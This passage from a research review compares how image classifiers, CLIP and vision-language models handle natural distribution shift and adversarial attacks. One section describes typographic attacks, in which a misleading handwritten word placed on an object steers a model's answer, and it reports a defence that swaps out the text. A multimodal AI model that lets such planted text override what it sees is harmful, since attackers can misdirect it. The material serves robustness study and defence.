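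A small transport set fails in the opposite way. Thick fog and a new background behind a bird both lie outside the usual perturbation budgets, so a network could resist every permitted perturbation and still classify every bird in front of water as a water bird. The set does cover smaller shifts, perhaps including slight sensor noise.

Jo and colleagues combine the two sets by allowing any mixture of groups and also letting the examples in each group move a limited distance. The limit is larger for small groups, whose few examples may represent them poorly. They measure distance between the network's internal representations of two images because they want it to reflect meaningful differences. A limit on this distance suits natural variation within a group, but it does not correspond to a limit on an attacker. A tiny change to the pixels can move an image a long way in the internal representation,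 so a guarantee stated in this distance may not cover the changes an attacker would make.

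## Are models that cope better with natural change also harder to attack?

The results on noise do not show whether the models people build become harder to attack as they get better at handling new environments. Gilmer gives a reason to expect that they do. He suggests that models lack robustness because they rely on spurious features, which would make vulnerability to attack a symptom of poor shift robustness. His example is a program that tells apples from oranges by checking whether a photograph has more red pixels than orange ones. The program could score 100% on photographs like those in its training set, but it would misclassify a green apple, and an attacker who knew the rule could make it fail by tinting a red apple.

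If the view is right, models that do better under natural shift should also tend to resist attacks better. Several large comparisons of image classifiers test this.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 with some measure meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

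Accuracy on shifted data is a misleading measure of robustness, because models that do better on ordinary data usually do better on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 percentage points where the first lost 5. To separate the two properties, they fitted a curve $\beta$ to the standard models that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy beyond this prediction:

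$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary test data and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on shifted data. If the curve predicts 70% for the first model in the example and 82% for the second, their effective robustness is 5 points and −6 points. Replacing each accuracy $a$ with $\log(a/(1-a))$ turns the curve into a straight line. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%.

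A method could raise effective robustness while making a model worse at everything, if ordinary accuracy fell far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method has to make both quantities positive.

One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet test set. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most robustness methods did not help models beat that prediction. The main exceptions among accurate models were some of those trained on much more data, whose effective robustness, the margin by which they beat the prediction, reached up to 2.1 points. The gain was unreliable, since one network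 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the gain does not seem to come from having more images of the same kind.

### How attack results relate to natural shift

Taori and colleagues attacked the models with projected gradient descent at four small budgets. Two budgets limited the change to each pixel value, to 0.5 and 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The other two limited only the $\ell_2$ length of the whole change, to 0.1 and 0.5 with pixel values running from 0 to 1. They averaged accuracy over the four attacks, so the result is milder than a worst case. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks, so a model's resistance to attack was practically no help in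 predicting how it would handle the new photographs.

The same paper gives a fuller breakdown that covers the other natural shifts. The breakdown's figures for ImageNetV2 differ by 0.01 from those given earlier, and each of the two video collections appears in it twice.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2: newly collected photographs | 0.25 | −0.04 |
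| ObjectNet: varied backgrounds and viewpoints | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that one older network got wrong | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Single video frames | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Worst of the neighbouring video frames | 0.65 and 0.52 | 0.84 and 0.70 |

Only the last row shows a strong link to robustness against attacks, and only that row measures a worst case. For each video frame, the researchers looked at up to 20 similar frames around it and counted the model as wrong if it misclassified any of them. The variations came from a camera, but this scoring resembles an attack because an attacker also looks for the most harmful of many nearly identical images. The link came largely from adversarially trained models, whose effective robustness on the two collections averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points.

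Those gains seldom made the models more useful. On the worst frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version in one collection and 0.7 points less accurate in the other. Their accuracy fell less from frame to frame, but it was lower to begin with.

Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Some models trained on more data had higher effective robustness, up to 29.1 points, though their training data may have included similar artwork. Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to attacks and effective robustness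 on ImageNet-R was only 0.30.

### One network trained in seven ways

The weak correlations are consistent with the theorem about noise, which links a model's error rate under Gaussian noise to the distance between noisy images and the model's errors. The theorem does not cover accuracy on new photographs, because a new photograph of a banana is not a noisy copy of an old one. It also depends on the whole error rate, whereas effective robustness excludes the part of performance that ordinary accuracy predicts.

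There is also a statistical reason for caution, because a correlation across existing models depends on which methods their developers happened to use. The results that Taori and colleagues list for versions of ResNet-50 show this. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except effective robustness, which is in percentage points.

| Training | Ordinary images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Corruptions | Average of four small attacks |
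|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | −0.8 | 41.6 | 21.2 |
| Large additional set of web photographs | 81.2 | 1.4 | 54.0 | 21.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | −0.5 | 50.8 | 26.0 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 0.7 | 53.9 | 29.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 75.8 | −0.1 | 58.3 | 33.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 0.2 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 0.5 | 32.4 | about 60 |

The extra web photographs improved every measure except accuracy under attack, which barely changed. Training with Gaussian noise doubled accuracy under attack, as expected from the geometry of noise, but added only about a point of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. In a collection made up mostly of these two kinds of model, robustness to natural change would show little or no positive correlation with accuracy under attack, even though noise training makes a network harder to attack. If developers routinely combined the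 two methods, the correlation might well be positive.

A correlation would also be hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness ranged only from about −1.4 to 2.1 points among the models with published figures, and sampling error on a test set of 10,000 photographs can obscure differences of that size. This problem is smaller for the other natural shifts, where models often differed more, yet the correlation with resistance to attacks was still mostly weak.

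AugMix and DeepAugment are forms of data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its training images. AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of an image. DeepAugment passes the image through a second network whose internal values have been distorted. Together they raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 points and accuracy under small attacks by 12.5 points. Because both improved, the result gives Gilmer's view some support.

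The network was still easy to attack. It lost 42 of its 76 points to tiny changes, whereas the adversarially trained network lost about 2 of its 62. The average also makes a weak model look more secure than it is. A network that withstood the mildest of the four attacks on every image but always failed under the other three would score 25%, even though an attacker who could choose among the four would succeed on every image.

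Augmentation is more valuable when added to adversarial training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on adversarially trained versions of Swin, a recent image network design. The tests used AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four strong attacks in which an image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds, and let each pixel value change by up to 4 steps. Without augmentation, the network was 48.7% accurate under attack. Adding random transformations raised this to 49.7%, and also blending pairs of images and their labels raised it to 54.9%. Liu and colleagues think augmentation kept the network from adapting too closely to the particular attacks used in training.

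### Pre-training and the choice of models

Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet models, including many pre-trained models, which are first trained on a larger or different task. Pre-training on 14 million images greatly improved performance under shift. For a large vision transformer (ViT), it raised the average score over ten test sets, seven of them shifted, from 35.4% to 57.4%. Its effect on resistance to attack depended on the network's design. Pre-training made ViT models harder to attack but Swin models easier to attack, even though it also improved the Swin models' scores under shift.

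Two methods of pre-training without labels showed even more clearly that shift robustness and attack resistance don't always improve together. MAE, which teaches a network to fill in hidden parts of images, raised a ViT's average score from 35.8% to 48.1% but made the network easier to attack, especially at larger budgets. MoCo v3, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, made a ResNet-50 harder to attack but barely changed its score, from 34.1% to 34.2%. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the two methods were tested on different networks. None of the networks trained without attacks came close to resisting attacks as well as the adversarially trained ones.

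The size of the perturbation budget can also change which model looks more robust. Earlier studies disagreed over whether transformers are harder to attack than older convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing budgets. They plotted accuracy over a range of budgets and found that some of the models with the highest accuracy on unperturbed inputs lost accuracy fastest as the budget grew.

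In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) found a closer relationship among models built mainly to resist attacks. They collected published defences for CIFAR-10, tested them with AutoAttack and measured their accuracy on three shifted sets: newly collected images, images from another source, and corrupted images. Models with higher adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three sets and to keep more of their adversarial robustness when the researchers attacked the shifted images.

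The two findings are compatible, and Croce and colleagues regard their results as agreeing with those of Taori and colleagues. The more robust defences in their collection were often more accurate on ordinary images too, and the comparison does not correct for this advantage, as a measure of effective robustness would. Better training recipes can improve a defence in every respect at once. This helps someone choosing among adversarially trained models, but it gives no reason to expect that a model improved only for natural shift will resist attacks.

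### Image-text models under shift and attack

The largest gains under natural shift came from a new kind of model. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled training images for the task.

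*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot classification closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shift. When the researchers instead fitted a classifier to CLIP's image representations using ImageNet's labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, so almost all of the gain in effective robustness disappeared.

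Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested whether CLIP was also harder to attack than standard ImageNet models of the same design. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the query attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, uses them to estimate which changes would cause errors, and can alter each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

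| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Standard ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Query attack | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Wrong label written on the image | 68.7 | 22.6 | 80.1 | 45.6 |

CLIP's ResNet-50 did much better than the standard ResNet-50 on renditions and somewhat better on ObjectNet, despite its lower accuracy on ImageNet, but it did far worse under the query attack. Its lower starting accuracy explains only part of the gap under attack, because it kept about half of its ordinary accuracy, while the standard model kept about three quarters.

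At this budget, attackers with full knowledge of the weights reduced nearly every model's accuracy to almost zero, so accuracy no longer distinguished the models. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the smallest harmful change that an attack could find. The median was about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale for the standard ResNet-50 and about a twentieth of a step for CLIP's version. Again, CLIP's additional errors on unaltered images may account for some of the difference.

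CLIP did worse in some tests, but its ResNet-50 scored between 52% and 54%, about the same as the standard version, when the attacker prepared changes on a different ImageNet network and tried them on the target. An ordinary ImageNet network is probably a better substitute for the standard version than for CLIP, so an attacker with a closer substitute for CLIP might be more successful against it.

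Part of CLIP's success under natural shift may come from similar images in its training data. Wang and colleagues removed test images that closely resembled some in a public collection included in that data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a set of artificially restyled images. The check covers only a small part of the training data, and ImageNetV2 is a poor test of whether CLIP's advantage is inflated, since CLIP was less accurate on it than the standard models anyway. The overlap therefore casts some doubt on the size of CLIP's advantage but does not explain the large improvement on renditions.

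### Misleading text in images

The last row of the table shows an attack that hardly affects standard classifiers. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported that attaching a handwritten label to an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on the label, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. The attacker needs no access to the model or its gradients.

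To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet test photograph. CLIP's ResNet-50 predicted the written class for 40.4% of the photographs, compared with 0.03% for the standard ResNet-50. The standard network still lost about 7 points of accuracy, presumably because the letters covered parts of the objects.

Standard classifiers are not trained to read, so the meaning of text in an image does not affect them. CLIP was trained on web images in which writing often names what the picture shows, so it learned to use writing as evidence of the content. This feature is spurious in the sense that the writing can be wrong, and attackers can exploit it by adding a false label. The broad training that helped CLIP recognise drawings and sculptures also exposed it to this new attack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that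 attacks become less effective as robustness to distribution shift improves.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with real objects. It used 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and each model had to choose between the object's name and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than with the writing covered. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the writing steered it to the wrong answer.

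Models of one design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the photographs with handwriting, depending on their training data. One model scored 71.2% after training on a data set filtered to keep only images and captions that an existing CLIP model rated as matching. A model trained on the same pool without that filter scored 88.7%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed on the older model's weakness, because a CLIP model that reads text in images would give higher ratings to pictures containing the words of their captions.

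Westerhoff and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which join an image encoder such as CLIP's to a language model and can answer questions about a picture. The results varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy with writing covered (%) | Accuracy with misleading word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
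| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models use the same CLIP image encoder, so the larger language model in the second seems to compensate for the encoder's weakness. But size was not enough, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2024 and 2025, lost only 2.7 and 8.2 points. This is encouraging, but the test is closer to a distribution shift than to a determined attack. The researchers did not choose words, handwriting or positions to defeat a particular model, and an average over such photographs is not a measure of what an attacker could achieve by trying many variants.

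More recent work shows that smaller open models remain vulnerable. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 600 pairs of images and questions from three collections of such attacks. Misleading text cut their average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6% on average. Deleting the text or changing its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object", raised accuracy to 86.6%.

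Blur and low contrast, which are also standard corruptions, did little to weaken the attack here. A model that can still read blurred writing has the kind of robustness that corruption tests measure, but the same ability lets it read the attacker's message. It also needs a way to decide when writing should count as evidence. Ignoring all text would not work, because people also use these models to read signs and documents.

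Lu and colleagues tried to supply this from outside the model. Their defence finds text in an image that might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the image, each replacing that text with different irrelevant words. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence accepts it. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image. Across four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, this corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused, and spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite an attack. The attacked images came from existing collections, so nobody had designed them to get past this defence.

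## Does training against attacks help when the environment changes?

Adversarial training has a mixed record on shifted data. For example, it helps with noise and blur but hurts in fog and at low contrast. When a shift breaks a spurious correlation, theory predicts that adversarial training makes a network perform worse, even though one might expect a network that ignores tiny pixel changes to rely on more meaningful features, such as an object's shape, and so to cope better.

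### How an attacker makes spurious features useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed linear regression, where a model predicts a number $Y$ by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. In their setting, a few core features determine $Y$ apart from random noise. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no further information about $Y$, so ordinary training on enough data gives them no weight.

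Now let an attacker add a change $\delta$ to the features $X$, with a size of at most $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm. This moves the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$, the sum of each change times its weight. The largest possible movement is $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where the $\ell_q$ norm is the *dual* of the attacker's norm, defined by $1/p+1/q=1$. The attacker moves the prediction in whichever direction adds to the existing error, so the worst squared error is

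$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

For Gaussian data, averaging this expression gives

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary error. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two grow with the size of the weights, so training against attacks penalises large weights, and the attacker's norm determines how their size counts. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the penalty depends on the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights.

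Spreading weight over several features lowers the $\ell_2$ norm of the weight vector. A single weight of 1 has norm 1, while two weights of 0.5 have norm 0.71. If a spurious feature closely follows a core one, shifting some of the weight to it reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy. The attacker must then divide the budget between two features instead of using it all on one.

An example with two features shows the effect. Suppose the target equals the core feature, which has variance 1, and the spurious feature is the core feature plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.2. The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the core feature and makes no error without an attack, so its loss under attack is $0.5^2=0.25$. A model with weights (0.5, 0.5) misses the target by half the noise, so its error has standard deviation $\sigma_\theta=0.1$.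 Its loss under attack is $0.01+0.056+0.125$, or about 0.19. Adversarial training minimizes this loss, so it favors the model that uses the spurious feature.

Suppose the environment then changes so that the spurious feature still has a variance of 1 but is now independent of the core feature. The table shows the average squared error of both models, with no attacker unless stated.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Before the shift | Under $\ell_2$ attack | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack | After the shift |
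|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

The model that does better under the $\ell_2$ attack has an error of 0.5 after the shift, half the error of always predicting the average. This would have been hard to predict from an ordinary test beforehand, where the two models' errors were 0 and 0.01.

The incentive to use the spurious feature disappears with an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change both features by 0.5 at once instead of dividing a budget between them. The weights add up to 1 in both models, so spreading them does not reduce the penalty, and the extra error raises the attacked loss to 0.34. The incentive returns if the spurious feature has larger values. If its values were three times as large, a weight of one sixth would have the same effect as one half does now, and the attacked loss would fall to about 0.17. Training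 against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker therefore favours spurious features whose values are too large for the budget to disrupt.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attackers, models trained with larger attack budgets put more weight on the spurious features. With an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations, models that used all five features were consistently more vulnerable than models that used only the core ones.

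The paper acknowledges the theorem's limits. The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of an object and its background, but an object's colour can be spurious and still belong to the object. The theorem also describes the goal of adversarial training rather than what training achieves with a finite data set. And it covers only linear models, so experiments are needed to show whether it is relevant to image networks.

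### Background reliance in twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They compared these networks with ordinarily trained versions on five data sets.

ImageNet-9 contains objects pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had a larger drop than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest $\ell_2$ budget, random-class backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

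For Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water, the researchers retrained each network's last layer on images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks then lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did.

Two other data sets mark which part of each image matters for its label, so the researchers could add noise to that part and to the rest separately. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, adversarial training under either norm made networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only $\ell_2$ training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features are smaller in scale when there are 1,000 classes, because a slight change to a background can make it resemble another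 class's background. Their explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of these features.

The last of the five, ObjectNet, is a natural shift, with photographs of household objects in unusual positions and rooms. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks did on ObjectNet, but about the same fraction on corrupted images. The researchers attribute the difference to spurious correlations, which ObjectNet breaks and corruptions leave intact. The comparison is imperfect because the corruption scores leave out the weather group, which includes fog, and ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background. Comparing fractions also does not fully correct for lower accuracy, because less accurate models may lose a larger fraction under shift however they were trained. When Taori and colleagues corrected for accuracy,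 resistance to attacks was only weakly linked to worse results on ObjectNet.

Lost accuracy is a concern in the other tests too, since the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_2$ budget scored only 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. But the ResNet-50 with the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget scored 54.5%, and the two sets of networks had similar accuracy at each of the five budget levels. If lower accuracy explained the greater reliance on backgrounds, both kinds of training should have increased it equally. The evidence that $\ell_2$ training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore fairly strong. With $\ell_\infty$ training, five or six of the ten networks relied more on backgrounds, which is about what chance would produce.

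An experiment in the same paper bears on Gilmer's suggestion that models are easy to attack because they rely on spurious features. The researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures from five classes were redder and most from the other five were greener. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became a more reliable sign of the class, by up to four times as much as ordinary accuracy did. The likely reason is that a spurious feature makes a network easier to attack only if the attacker can alter it, and a tint is hard to remove. The tint changes an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 8, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are commonly limited to around 0.5.

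### When perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features

Some of the wider networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested relied less on backgrounds after $\ell_\infty$ training, which their theorem does not explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which this happens. They studied a linear classifier that chooses between two labels using a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a share $\zeta$ of the training data, which is the strength of the bias. At $\zeta=0.5$ the spurious feature is useless, and at 0.95 it is wrong for only one example in twenty.

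The other quantity that matters is how easily a classifier can tell the two values of a feature apart. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and its *separability* is

$$m=\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ describes the spread of each cluster. For a feature that is a single number, $m$ is the squared ratio of the centre's distance from zero to the standard deviation. At $m=1$, a classifier can read the feature's value correctly 84% of the time, and at $m=9$ it almost never fails.

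Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change as the model changes. Wang, Pan and Wang therefore trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb every training example, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed examples. They compared the two classifiers on unperturbed data in which the spurious feature matched the label half the time.

When the bias was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core one, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations made the second classifier worse on the shifted data. With a moderate bias, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved its performance on that data over a broad range of separabilities. They could also improve it under a strong bias if the core feature was easier to separate. The $\ell_2$ experiments showed only scattered gains, which the researchers attributed to noise.

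A rough calculation suggests why. An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves every feature by the same amount towards the wrong label, so it removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. Suppose both features have centres at a distance of 1 and the spurious feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. Its average signal towards the right label is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, compared with 1 for the core feature. Moving both by 0.1 removes 17% of the spurious signal but only 10% of the core signal, so a classifier trained on the perturbed data relies relatively more on the core feature. If the spurious feature's centre is instead at 2 and it agrees 95% of the time, its average signal is 1.8. The same attack then removes only 6% of the spurious signal, so the classifier relies relatively more on the spurious feature.

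These results are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues, who also found that the harm from $\ell_\infty$ training depends on the spurious feature being large. But the experiments all used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two numbers per example, and the main theoretical results assume a budget of only 0.01 with centres between 0.5 and 3. Ordinary adversarial training gave a similar pattern on the same data. Nobody has a good way to measure the separability of a background or an object in photographs, so developers cannot yet use these conditions to predict whether training will help.

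### Small budgets and corrupted images

Corruptions usually leave the link between an object and its background intact, so the argument about spurious features gives no reason to expect harm from them. Yet early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images. Ford and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020) found that it lowered accuracy on corrupted handwritten digits and could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

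In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) suspected that the perturbation budget had affected the results of earlier studies, which had mostly used published networks whose developers chose a budget for defence. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks with a range of budgets. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the corrupted scores are averages over 15 corruptions at five strengths.

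| Training of a ResNet-18 | Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, best $\ell_\infty$ budget | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, best $\ell_2$ budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| AugMix with a consistency penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

The best $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 was one step on the 0-to-255 scale for each pixel value. At eight steps, the usual budget for defence, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted ones falls with it. But the budget alone can't explain the earlier disagreement, because the network that Ford and colleagues tested was also trained at eight steps and still gained accuracy on corrupted images. That network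 was larger and used different training settings.

The gain on CIFAR-10 extends to changes far larger than the budget. The best $\ell_2$ budget was 0.1, but the average distance between a clean image and its corrupted version ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. A guarantee for changes of length 0.1 does not cover such distances. Kireev and colleagues suggest a mechanism similar to the one for Gaussian noise, in which moving the nearest error further away also reduces errors at greater distances.

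Adversarial training also avoids a weakness of training with noise. Gaussian noise vectors of a given strength all have nearly the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images can specialise in that length. One such network had its lowest loss near the noise level used in training and did worse at lower levels. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training covers every change up to the budget, and adding clean images to it made little difference.

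Adversarial training helped much less on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best result was less than one point above ordinary training. The augmentation method AugMix, combined with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, did far better on both data sets. Adding a version of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal layers as well as the image raised AugMix's score on corrupted ImageNet-100 from 59.3% to 61.1%, but lowered its score on clean images by 1.3 points.

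Here too, the averages hide some losses, since accuracy in fog and at low contrast fell even with the smallest $\ell_2$ budget. The adversarially trained networks also did no better on natural photographs of unusual scenes. On the ImageNet-100 classes in ImageNet-A, ordinary training scored 5.9% and the two kinds of adversarial training scored 5.0% and 5.5%. On ImageNet-R, all three scored 33.2%. The researchers had chosen the budgets based on results on corruptions, so other budgets might have done slightly better on these sets, but there is no sign of a general gain.

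### Retraining for a new task

A developer who moves a network to a new setting can often retrain it on some labelled data collected there. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 new image tasks. They tested two methods, training only a new final layer on the fixed network's internal features and retraining the whole network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the tasks.

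| New task | Final layer only: ordinary | Final layer only: adversarial | Whole network: ordinary | Whole network: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

Across all 12 tasks, the adversarially trained networks outscored standard ones by an average of about five points with a new final layer, but by less than one point with full retraining. They did so even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. The best of them were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects in images.

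Much of the average gain comes from the two CIFAR tasks, whose small images Salman and colleagues enlarged to ImageNet size. An enlarged image spreads each original pixel over several and lacks the finest detail, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little. The best $\ell_2$ budgets were 3 and 1 for these tasks and about a tenth as large for most others. When the researchers shrank the images of all 12 tasks to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, accuracy on the other tasks changed with the budget almost exactly as it did on the CIFAR tasks. This supports the explanation and suggests that large budgets suit coarse images more than unfamiliar ones.

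Moayeri and colleagues took their 20 networks from the collection that Salman and colleagues released, so networks from the same collection both transfer well and depend more on backgrounds. The two findings are compatible because the retraining data differed. In the transfer tasks, the new training and test images came from the same source, and a new final layer could learn which features to use. In Waterbirds, the retraining images still linked birds to backgrounds, and the test images broke that link. Better internal features help when labelled data from the new environment are available, but they don't ensure that an unchanged model will work well there.

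### Bird recordings and the choice of method

The clearest recent gain under a natural shift is in audio classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, which often capture several species calling at once. Adversarial training raised a score that averages precision over species by up to 10.5% (relative) on unattacked recordings, and it also made the networks harder to attack.

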